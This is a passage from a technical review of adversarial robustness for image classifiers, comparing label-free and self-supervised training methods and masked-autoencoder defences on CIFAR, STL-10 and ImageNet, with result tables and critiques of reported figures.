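Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, justify this by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

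$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x'),f(x)\big).$$

The first part is the ordinary error on clean images. The second is the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change. It can be measured without labels because it doesn't depend on whether the original prediction was right. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the first part is about 13 percentage points and the gap between clean and robust accuracy is about 41, so most of the error is the kind that unlabelled images can reduce.

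"Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?" tests two targets for the unlabelled images: a fixed pseudo-label and the network's own current prediction for the clean image. Its final method, UAT++, uses both. The paper compares UAT++ with an "oracle" that trains on the same images with their true labels, including on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | SVHN, robust accuracy |
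|---|---|---|
| Labelled only (4,000 for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for SVHN) | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Plus unlabelled (32,000 and 60,000) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same extra images with true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The last two rows meet every condition except a strong attack, since the test used a 20-step version of the fast gradient sign method. By these figures, unlabelled images provide 94% of the gain from labelled ones on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. Uesato and colleagues report 97.6% and 97.9%, which seem to be ratios of the accuracies rather than of the gains.

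*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result with RST, which combines pseudo-labels with TRADES. On SVHN, training on 531,000 extra images raised accuracy under PGD attack from 75.3% to 86.0% without their labels and to 86.4% with them.

Mistakes in the pseudo-labels reduce robustness surprisingly little. When Uesato and colleagues replaced half of the labels with random wrong ones, robust accuracy fell by less than ten points. A weak classifier's errors are more realistic because they follow a pattern. Even when such a classifier mislabelled 48% of the images, the final network was 6.3 points more robust than one trained on the labelled images alone. They argue that a mislabelled image still trains the network to keep its prediction stable around that image.

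Both teams also added images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web-search collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. With 500,000 of them, Carmon and colleagues reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest version of PGD, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. Uesato and colleagues made a similar comparison with a stronger attack, which targets each wrong class in turn. Training the same network with 200,000 extra images raised accuracy by 5.1 points under the weaker attack but only 0.8 under the stronger one. With a much deeper network, the gain under the stronger attack rose to 3.7 points. The gain from extra images therefore depended on both the attack and the size of the network.

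### Why unlabelled images can be enough

Both teams proved their results in a simplified model by Schmidt and colleagues. An image has $d$ coordinates and belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$. It equals $y\mu$ plus random noise, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector whose coordinates have a typical size of 1. An attack may shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon < 1/2$. The classifier is linear, and its weights are the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$.

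Suppose $n_0$ labelled images are enough to classify at least two thirds of clean images correctly. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can be robust with fewer than about $n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ images, ignoring a logarithmic factor. This is far more than $n_0$ when $d$ is very large. Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional images need no labels.

Their argument follows the steps of pseudo-labelling. A first classifier, trained on the $n_0$ labelled images, gives each unlabelled image $x_i$ a pseudo-label $\hat{y}_i$. The weights of the final classifier are then

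$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{y}_i x_i = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{y}_i y_i\Big)\mu + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{noise}_i .$$

If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the first bracket is $2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3$, so the first term is $\mu/3$. A linear classifier with no offset makes the same decisions with $\mu/3$ as with $\mu$. The wrong labels therefore shorten the useful part of the weights but don't change its direction, and the noise term shrinks as $m$ grows.

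The guarantee requires $288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled images, 72 times as many as the equivalent guarantee for labelled images, which has a factor of 4 in place of 288. Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result in which a single labelled image is enough. If only half of the unlabelled images belong to the two classes, the method needs twice as many images from those classes.

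We can infer little about CIFAR-10 from the model. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound, including its logarithmic factor, is $n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}/(8\log d)$. Even with $n_0=1$ and the largest allowed $\varepsilon$, this exceeds one image only when $d$ is above about 145,000, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. The theorem explains how unlabelled images could replace labelled ones, but the evidence that this happens comes from the experiments.

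### BYORL and its 500 labels

Pseudo-labelling needs a reasonable first classifier, and a few hundred labelled images may not be enough to train one. In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021) use BYORL, an adversarial version of BYOL, to train an encoder on all the images without labels. They then train a linear classifier on the few labelled ones.

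BYOL trains an online network to predict the output of a slowly averaged target network. Let $v$ and $v'$ be two views of an image, $\kappa_\theta$ the online network with its prediction step, and $\gamma_\xi$ the target network. BYORL first looks for the perturbation of $v$ that makes the prediction worst, then trains the online network on the result:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{sim}\big(\kappa_\theta(v+\delta),\gamma_\xi(v')\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = 2-2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\kappa_\theta(v+\hat\delta),\gamma_\xi(v')\big).$$

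It repeats this with the two views swapped and adds the losses.

BYORL guards against collapse by leaving out a loss term. Gowal and colleagues considered also passing the clean view through the online network and making the two online predictions agree. They found that this made collapse more likely, because a network with constant output is perfectly stable under attack. In BYORL, the prediction for the attacked view only has to match the output of the target network, which changes slowly and receives no gradient.

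BYORL also needs an unusually strong attack during training. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, under a test attack that combines most of AutoAttack with another strong attack.

| PGD steps in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.26% | 81.44% | 80.29% | 79.60% |
| Robust accuracy | 1.05% | 37.88% | 42.58% | 43.41% |

When the training attack uses five steps, as in ACL, almost no robustness remains. Gowal and colleagues conclude that label-free training without negatives is more prone to gradient masking than supervised adversarial training. A training attack that was too weak may also explain why Kim, Ha and colleagues' reimplementation of BYORL scored only 0.01% under AutoAttack.

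BYORL's best-known result uses a different norm, $\ell_2$, with a budget of 128/255. With 500 labels and 500,000 extra unlabelled images, it reached 75.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best previous result, which used all 50,000 labels, was 72.91%. Using all the labels raised BYORL's accuracy only to 77.61%.

The headline comparison did not use equal data. When BYORL trained on CIFAR-10 images alone, it reached 65.43% with 500 labels, compared with 69.24% for a supervised network that used all the labels. The 500,000 extra images also depended indirectly on labels, because Carmon and colleagues selected them from Tiny Images using a classifier trained to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes. Someone with only 500 labels could not have chosen those images in the same way.

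A fairer test compares BYORL with pseudo-labelling on the same images, with the same network and strong attack. With 1% of the labels, BYORL matches or beats pseudo-labelling with 10% to 20% of them. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, it stays ahead even when both methods use all the labels. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it is up to twice as accurate with few labels but trails by a few percentage points with many. Gowal and colleagues suspect that the usual augmentations are too strong for the harder $\ell_\infty$ attack. Weaker recolouring raised robust accuracy, but only by 0.34 percentage points.

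On ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, BYORL reached 31.57% robust accuracy with 1% of the labels, 41.58% with 10% and 45.44% with all of them. The best supervised result at the time was 47.00%.

### Contrastive pretraining before pseudo-labelling

Label-free pretraining can also improve the pseudo-labels. Jiang and colleagues pretrain an encoder with ACL on all the images, then finetune it on the labelled ones to produce pseudo-labels for the rest. They then restart from the ACL weights and run adversarial training on all the images.

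With 1% of CIFAR-10's labels, this gave 50.67% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.46% for UAT++ without pretraining. Clean accuracy was 75.66% with pretraining and 41.88% without. With 10% of the labels, accuracy under PGD was almost the same, at 51.09% with pretraining and 50.43% without. Pretraining therefore helps robustness most when the labelled images alone can't produce a usable first classifier. The type of pretraining also matters, since the patch-guessing task Selfie reached only 37.75% with 1% of the labels.

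Luo and colleagues repeated the ACL experiment with AutoAttack and measured 45.65% accuracy with 1% of the labels. They had no AutoAttack result for UAT++, but that stronger attack could only lower its 30.46%, so ACL's lead must be at least 15 points. Their own method, DynACL++, which weakens augmentation during training and uses pseudo-labels from clustering, reached 46.95% with 1% of the labels and 48.56% with 10%.

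The strongest evidence for label-free pretraining is that DynACL++ reached 46.95% with 500 labels, slightly above the 46.23% that plain supervised adversarial training reached with all 50,000. However, DynACL++ also used TRADES finetuning on pseudo-labels, so the two numbers come from different protocols.

### Results with all the labels

Label-free methods have more difficulty outperforming supervised adversarial training when every label is available. Luo and colleagues evaluated a ResNet-18 on three datasets using SLF and AutoAttack.

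| Training | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-100 | Robust, STL-10 | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | Clean, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | 46.23% | 23.27% | 29.21% | 84.35% | 58.98% | 49.38% |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 8.72% | 26.51% | 77.90% | 42.93% | 78.19% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 15.68% | 33.24% | 79.32% | 45.34% | 71.21% |
| AdvCL, without ImageNet | 37.46% | 15.45% | 45.26% | 73.23% | 37.58% | 72.11% |
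| DynACL | 45.04% | 19.25% | 46.59% | 77.41% | 45.73% | 69.67% |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 20.05% | 47.21% | 79.81% | 52.26% | 70.93% |

On CIFAR-10, DynACL++ roughly matches its supervised counterpart in robustness but is 4.5 points less accurate on clean images. Luo and colleagues describe the result as the first time a self-supervised method beat its supervised counterpart, but the lead is only 0.23 points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, DynACL++ trails by 3.2 points on attacked images and 6.7 on clean ones.

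The methods compared on STL-10 probably trained on different amounts of data, which makes the 18-point win less impressive than it looks. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones. Plain supervised adversarial training can use only the labelled images, and its clean accuracy of 49.38% suggests that they are too few. Label-free pretraining can use all 105,000. Luo and colleagues do not state whether their encoders did, but it is likely, because even the weakest label-free method had high clean accuracy.

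If so, the STL-10 result shows a practical advantage, since unlabelled images are usually easy to get. It does not show that the label-free objective is better. Testing that would require also training the supervised network on the same 100,000 images with pseudo-labels, which the UAT++ and RST experiments suggest would help it a lot. The extra images alone are also not enough for robustness, since RoCL has the highest clean accuracy on STL-10 but the lowest robust accuracy.

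### A stronger supervised baseline

The supervised row in that table is plain adversarial training with well-tuned settings. Supervised TRADES is a closer comparison because DynACL++ uses TRADES in its pseudo-label stage. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with supervised TRADES on CIFAR-10, then froze the encoder and fitted a new linear classifier on clean images, as they did for the label-free methods. It reached 47.60% under AutoAttack and 83.74% on clean images, both higher than DynACL++.

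DeACL, which trains a student to match a SimCLR teacher, was slightly more accurate than TRADES on attacked images in the same experiments, averaging 48.15% over three runs. On clean images, it was 3.7 points less accurate than TRADES. On CIFAR-100, TRADES was more accurate than DeACL by 1.2 points on attacked images and 7.5 points on clean images.

ProFeAT, which adds a projection head to DeACL, provides the strongest evidence that training without labels can fully match supervised adversarial training. With a WideResNet-34-10, it beats TRADES on clean and attacked images from both CIFAR datasets. Its robust lead on CIFAR-10 is 0.36 points, which is close to a tie because repeated runs of ProFeAT varied by about 0.2. The 1.1-point lead on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. Both methods used the same training images, finetuning and attack. However, the comparison may favor ProFeAT because its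 student also benefited from AutoAugment, and newer supervised methods are much more robust than TRADES.

ProFeAT also loses less robustness than TRADES when the training attack uses fewer steps. When Addepalli and colleagues cut the attack from five steps to two on CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 0.7 points for ProFeAT and 1.8 points for TRADES.

### Whether label-free encoders transfer better

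Supervised training keeps features that separate its own classes, so a label-free encoder might do better on a new task even if it only matches a supervised one on the original task. Addepalli and colleagues tested this by transferring encoders to STL-10 with SLF. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, and all the encoders in a column were pretrained on the same images.

| Network | Pretraining | CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | CIFAR-100 → STL-10 |
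|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES, with labels | 22.26% | 19.54% |
| ResNet-18 | DeACL | 30.71% | 16.25% |
| ResNet-18 | ProFeAT | 30.95% | 20.55% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES, with labels | 30.49% | 11.26% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | DeACL | 28.43% | 13.49% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ProFeAT | 31.65% | 19.46% |

ProFeAT does better than supervised training in all four comparisons, by 1 to 9 points. DeACL does better in two and worse in two, so training without labels doesn't guarantee better transfer. The supervised results are also inconsistent. The larger TRADES network is eight points better than the smaller one after pretraining on CIFAR-10 but eight points worse after pretraining on CIFAR-100.

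The results are more consistent with AFF. ProFeAT encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 beat TRADES encoders by about three points on both STL-10 and Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. With CIFAR-100 pretraining, the difference was only about 0.2 points. This may be because a supervised network keeps more varied features when it trains on a hundred classes than on ten.

BYORL shows a similar pattern. Gowal and colleagues transferred encoders from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where BYORL reached 14.82% robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, compared with 7.21% for the supervised encoder. On STL-10, the two were almost equal. In both cases, they trained the classifiers on adversarial images.

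### The 3SAT result

The largest claimed win for self-supervision comes from Fang and colleagues, who report that a ResNet-18 trained with 3SAT on CIFAR-10 reaches 66.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.55% on clean images.

3SAT separates the two training tasks by giving them different images. The self-supervised part is ordinary BYOL on two augmented views, $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{x}^+$. The adversarial part uses the original photograph $x$ and an attacked copy of it:

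$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\tilde{x},\tilde{x}^+) + s(e)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x,x+\delta), \qquad s(e)=\max\Big(0,\frac{e-W}{K-W}\Big).$$

Here $\ell$ is BYOL's squared distance between normalised outputs, $e$ is the current epoch, $K$ is the total number of epochs, and $W$ is the length of a warm-up without attacks. On CIFAR-10, $W$ is 0 and $K$ is 1,000, so the adversarial loss has half its full weight at epoch 500. An image and its attacked copy look almost identical, so the encoder can easily reduce their loss by collapsing. The slow increase gives the encoder time to learn useful features first. On CIFAR-100, a warm-up of 200 epochs raised robust accuracy from 24.96% to 28.04%.

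Each step needs only one attacked image, while ACL and DynACL need two. Fang and colleagues report 14.3 hours of pretraining, about half of DynACL's time.

The next table sets 3SAT beside the CIFAR-10 results of Luo and colleagues, all with a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack.

| Pretraining | SLF | ALF | AFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | 46.23% | 47.00% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 29.69% | 45.02% |
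| ACL | 37.62% | 40.91% | 49.46% |
| DynACL | 45.04% | 45.72% | 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 47.95% | 50.31% |
| 3SAT | 49.73% | 54.81% | 66.79% |

The 66.79% comes from AFF, so it is not a result for training without labels. Fang and colleagues compare it with the best supervised ResNet-18 on RobustBench, which scores 11 points lower. Sehwag and colleagues trained that network with added generated images, so it had more data than 3SAT, which makes 3SAT's lead even more surprising.

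There are good reasons to doubt 3SAT's number. AFF takes 25 epochs and uses the same labelled images for every method, so only the starting weights should differ much. DynACL's starting weights improve on supervised ones by 1.6 points, whereas 3SAT's would have to improve on them by almost 18. 3SAT's clean accuracy is just as odd, because Kim and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 92.82% with ordinary supervised training, so 3SAT would have gained robustness without losing clean accuracy.

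Much larger networks on RobustBench have similar scores. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, lists three RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies of 66.1%, 70.7% and 71.1%. All three use a WideResNet-70-16, which has more than twenty times as many weights as a ResNet-18. The most robust model in this year's review of the leaderboard has 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. 3SAT would thus match that model's clean accuracy and the robustness of one of the three larger networks, using a small network and no extra images.

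The RobustSSL leaderboard for robust self-supervised encoders offers a closer comparison because it tests each encoder with the same finetuning methods. The best earlier result from this field that Fang and colleagues cite is 50.60%, which DynACL with invariant regularisation reached after adversarial full finetuning (AFF).

Two features of 3SAT make a weak evaluation especially risky. It trains without negatives and with only five PGD steps, the setting in which BYORL kept 1.05% robust accuracy. It also passes clean and attacked images through shared normalisation layers. In the supervised experiments on dual batch normalisation, a network with shared layers scored 49.75% under PGD but 7.03% under AutoAttack. A correct AutoAttack run would expose either problem, so the result depends heavily on whether Fang and colleagues ran theirs correctly.

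Their tables also contain small mistakes. They list RoCL at 8.72% after ALF on CIFAR-10, while Luo and colleagues report 29.69%. That 8.72% is RoCL's result on CIFAR-100 after SLF, so someone probably copied it from the wrong column. In the few-label results, they give 3SAT's gain in clean accuracy as 7.06 points, but their own figures differ by 6.56. Neither mistake changes 3SAT's scores. No independent reproduction seems to have appeared, although Fang and colleagues link to their code.

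The SLF result is less striking but more relevant to the question of labels. 3SAT's reported accuracy is 49.73% under attack and 89.14% on clean images, about two and five points higher than the TRADES ResNet-18. Both methods use the same training images, and 3SAT's classifier is trained on clean ones. On CIFAR-100, 3SAT's reported robust accuracy of 28.04% is almost five points above that of TRADES, while its clean accuracy is about a point lower. If another group confirms these figures with AutoAttack, 3SAT would be the clearest case of label-free training beating a standard supervised method on a small network.

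## Masked image modelling and vision transformers

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, so an attack on it cannot work by pushing the representations of two views apart. It usually trains a vision transformer (ViT), while most of the adversarial methods described so far use ResNets. Three claims about this kind of pretraining are easy to confuse. The evidence contradicts the claim that it makes a transformer robust by itself, supports fairly well the claim that it gives supervised adversarial training better starting weights, and suggests that attacks during pretraining add a little more robustness.

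### Masked autoencoders without adversarial training

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, compared five ways of training ViT-B, a transformer with 87 million weights. They finetuned each network on clean, labelled ImageNet images and attacked it with perturbation budgets well below ImageNet's usual 4/255. MAE predicts the pixels of hidden patches, BEiT and PeCo predict which code in a fixed codebook represents each hidden patch, and MoCo v3 is contrastive.

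| ViT-B on ImageNet | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

MAE is the least robust network under every attack, although it is more accurate than the supervised network on clean images. Huang and colleagues attribute this to MAE's training to predict raw pixels, which requires it to learn fine textures, while attacks mostly change fine detail. When the researchers removed the fine detail from clean images, MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks.

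That result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the codebook methods also rely on a separately trained network for their codes. The pattern is also less clear under AutoAttack. PeCo leads BEiT by six points under PGD but trails it slightly under AutoAttack, and both trail the supervised network.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska reached a more favourable view of MAE in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*. MAE did better than ResNet-50 encoders on most of their label-free measures, which they credit to its objective rather than the transformer. The two results are compatible because Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured how far attacks move the pretrained encoder's features, while Huang and colleagues attacked the decisions of a finetuned classifier. Finetuning on clean images can make features fragile, and even features that move little can cross a nearby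 class boundary.

Ordinary masked pretraining gives no useful protection against adversarial attacks at the usual ImageNet perturbation budget. *Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a finetuned MAE had 83.05% accuracy on clean images, 0.25% under PGD at 4/255 and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

### DINO and DINOv2

DINO is a self-distilled encoder, meaning it learns from an averaged copy of itself. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) reports no significant difference in robustness between DINO and supervised transformers when the attacker has full access to the network. Gupta and colleagues had also found no consistent advantage for DINO over a supervised transformer.

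Replacing a ResNet-50 with a transformer has no consistent effect on adversarial robustness. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, DINO is more robust with the transformer, but MoCo v3 is less robust.

DINOv2 learns better features from more data, but it is just as easy to attack. *Dithering Defense* gives results for the smallest version of DINOv2 under PGD at 3/255.

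| Task | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 94.89% | 0.00% |
| Segmentation overlap | 79.26% | 10.50% |
| Retrieval precision | 84.46% | 0.46% |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 6.41 |

Kowalczuk and colleagues found that a larger DINOv2 was no more robust on CIFAR-10, where the small and base versions both had 0% accuracy under attack at 8/255. In depth estimation, the base version of DINOv2 had a smaller error than DINO on clean images (0.46 against 0.61) but a larger one under attack (2.74 against 1.79).

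*Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that DINOv2 performs well under blur, JPEG compression and the removal of colour, but that plain PGD ruins its performance on every task tested. Robustness to common distortions therefore does not predict robustness under attack.

Making the released encoders more robust after pretraining can require little additional training. *Robustness Tokens* trains only ten extra input vectors for each of the eight published DINOv2 models, using 1,600 ImageNet images.

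### Starting weights for supervised adversarial training

An encoder with no robustness of its own can still be a good place to start adversarial training. Two teams compared MAE weights with random ones, using AutoAttack. You and colleagues trained a ViT-B, and Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, trained a ViT-S, which has about 22 million weights. (This is a different team from the one behind AIR and coreset selection.)

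| Network, dataset and budget | Clean, random start → MAE | Robust, random start → MAE |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet, 4/255 | 56.97% → 69.67% | 19.50% → 34.56% |
| ViT-S, ImageNet, 4/255 | 66.02% → 69.98% | 31.40% → 35.64% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.36% → 85.97% | 26.17% → 50.49% |

MAE improves both kinds of accuracy in all three comparisons, but the largest gains partly reflect weak baselines. You et al. ran adversarial training for only 20 epochs, which is very short for a network that starts from random weights. Xu et al. trained for 100 epochs, and the gain on ImageNet was about four points.

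Transformers also learn poorly from small datasets. The 26.17% on CIFAR-10 is 20 points below Luo and colleagues' supervised ResNet-18, which has half as many weights, so much of MAE's 24-point gain makes up for a disadvantage that ResNets don't have. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments use 5 million generated images, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from CIFAR-10 images alone.

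Ordinary supervised pretraining also helps. With the same ViT-S and ImageNet finetuning, it gave 33.70% robust accuracy, about two points less than MAE. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SimMIM, a similar masked method, gave no advantage over random weights, even after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K. The benefit of masked pretraining therefore seems real but depends on the recipe.

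### Noisy image modelling and cleaning by reconstruction

Researchers normally discard a masked autoencoder's decoder after pretraining. You et al. found a use for it by changing the pretraining task to noisy image modelling, in which the network learns to reconstruct a clean image from a whole copy with Gaussian noise added to every pixel.

At test time, their defence, De³, adds noise to the incoming image, reconstructs it, and classifies the reconstruction:

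$$\hat{y} = c\big(g(f(x'+\sigma\eta))\big).$$

Here $x'$ is an image that may be adversarial, $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise, $f$ and $g$ are the pretrained encoder and decoder, and $c$ is a separate classifier. A noise level of $\sigma = 70$ on the 0–255 pixel scale is 17.5 times the attack's budget of 4. The noise is meant to swamp the perturbation so that the decoder removes both. You et al. finetune $c$ on reconstructed images so that it adapts to their flaws.

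The noise level varies from image to image during pretraining because a network trained at a single level reconstructs badly at any other. Training at many levels also lets the user choose $\sigma$ later without retraining. A larger $\sigma$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. The table gives ImageNet results for ViT-B at 4/255.

| Pretraining | Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
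| Noisy image modelling | None | 82.58% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| Noisy image modelling | Cleaning, $\sigma = 70$ | 78.68% | 34.61% | 23.24% |
| Noisy image modelling | Cleaning, $\sigma = 140$ | 70.69% | 39.82% | 33.70% |
| MAE | Hide 75% of patches, then fill them in | 44.96% | 11.58% | 2.58% |
| MAE | Supervised adversarial training | 69.67% | 39.65% | 34.56% |

The first row shows that all the protection comes from the cleaning step, and that learning to remove noise does not make the classifier robust. Filling in hidden patches with MAE is a poor substitute for the cleaning step because it loses too much of the image.

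With $\sigma = 140$, cleaning does about as well as a short, 20-epoch run of adversarial training. You et al. acknowledge that longer training gives much better results, and Xu et al. later reached 54.28% with a network of the same size.

### Attacks that take the cleaning step into account

An attacker who knows about De³ can compute gradients through the decoder as well as the classifier. You et al. argue that the random noise makes this harder, since even an attacker with full access to the network can't know which noise the defence will draw. The noise is a weak safeguard, because the attacker can average the gradient over many draws and find a perturbation that works for most of them.

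They tested for this with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages in this way. Accuracy was 11 points lower than under PGD with $\sigma = 70$, but only six points lower with $\sigma = 140$, close to the five-point gap for the adversarially trained network. At high noise, the defence therefore seems to withstand an informed attack on about a third of images, though an attack with more steps and more draws could lower that figure.

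Other cleaning methods score much higher, mostly because the attacker doesn't know about them. In *Dithering Defense*, DINOv2 keeps 79.42% accuracy under PGD when a diffusion model first adds strong noise to the image and then removes it. But the paper's main tests attack the encoder as if there were no cleaning step. Even flipping the image horizontally raises accuracy from 0% to 31.45% in those tests, and an attacker who expected the flip could easily allow for it.

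*Dithering Defense* proposes reducing each colour channel to a few levels, spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels and blurring the result. With three levels, accuracy is 90.83% on clean images and 79.55% under the strongest of the three standard attacks. Belousov and colleagues also report that the defence still works against an attacker who knows about it. Dithering has no usable gradient, so this attacker rounds the colours during the attack but computes gradients as if the rounding changed nothing. This approximation may miss perturbations that an exact method would find, so the result is weaker evidence than an attack through De³'s decoder, which has a gradient.

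### Denoising masked autoencoders and certified robustness

Random noise can also support a guarantee against all attacks of a given size. In *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022) add Gaussian noise to an image, hide 75% of its patches, and train an autoencoder to reconstruct the clean original. Unlike MAE's loss, theirs also covers the visible patches, because the network has to remove noise from them.

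They then discard the decoder and finetune the encoder on noisy, labelled images for use in randomized smoothing, which returns the network's most common prediction over noisy copies of the image. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

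can change the answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$.

A network that predicts the right class more consistently under noise has a larger certified radius, so pretraining on noisy images should help. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that each method classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The rival method cleans the noisy image with a diffusion model and then classifies it with BEiT.

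| Method | Weights | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 857 million | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, ViT-B | 87 million | 69.6% | 57.9% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, ViT-L | 304 million | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

Each result uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves every result in a row. Even so, the ViT-B has a tenth of the competing model's weights and does better at the larger radii.

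The radii are small compared with the sizes of $\ell_\infty$ attacks. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so changing each one by 4/255 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6.1. A radius of 3 guarantees safety only against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to about 2/255, and the best network reaches that radius on 27.5% of images.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by freezing each encoder and training only a linear layer on top. At a radius of 0.5, the denoising encoder had 45.3% certified accuracy and an ordinary MAE had 13.3%. Adding noise during pretraining therefore makes the frozen features much more stable under noise. In finetuning, adding a loss term that rewards consistent predictions under noise raised ViT-L's certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 45.8% to 53.7%.

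### MIMIR's attack and loss

MIMIR replaces random noise with an attack. Qi and Shah describe earlier adversarial forms of masked modelling, such as ADIOS, which chooses the masks adversarially, and AdPE, which perturbs the positions that the transformer assigns to patches, but these mainly aim at clean accuracy. MIMIR aims at robustness. Each training step has four parts:

1. Divide the image $x$ into patches and hide 75% of them at random.
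2. Perturb the visible patches with one step of PGD, within a budget of 8/255, to make the reconstruction worse.
3. Pass the perturbed patches through the encoder $f$ to get features $z$, and have the decoder $g$ reconstruct the clean image from them.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the reconstruction error and the information that $z$ keeps about the attacked input.

The attack and the training loss are

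$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{MSE}\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\,x\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(g(z),\,x\big)+\lambda\, I(x+\delta^*,\,z),$$

where $z = f(x+\delta^*)$ and MSE is the mean squared error. The target is always the clean image, so the network has to undo the attack as well as fill in the hidden patches. Perturbing the hidden patches would have no effect, since the encoder never receives them.

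The mutual information $I$ measures how much one can learn about the attacked image from its features. It is very hard to estimate for images, so Xu and colleagues use a substitute called HSIC, which is high when similar images have similar features. They set $\lambda$ to $10^{-5}$.

Their reasoning is that good reconstruction forces the features to keep information about $x$. If the penalty then reduces the total information, what disappears should be information about the perturbation. They express this as

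$$I(x+\delta,z) = I(x,z)+I(\delta,z),$$

assuming that $x$ and $\delta$ are independent. An attack computes $\delta$ from $x$, so they are not independent, and the equation can fail even when they are. Suppose $x$ and $\delta$ are separate coin flips worth 0 or 1, and $z$ is their sum. The left side is then 1.5 bits, but the right side is only 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on $I(x+\delta,z)$, which implies that if the features carry little information about the attacked image, an ordinary classifier must often label the reconstruction differently from that image. They treat this disagreement as a sign that the reconstruction has removed the attack. But with ten equally common classes, features that carry no information would produce disagreement 90% of the time, because the labels would match only by chance. The bound therefore doesn't show whether the reconstruction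 has cleaned the image or destroyed it, so the case for the penalty depends on experiments.

### How much the attack and the penalty add

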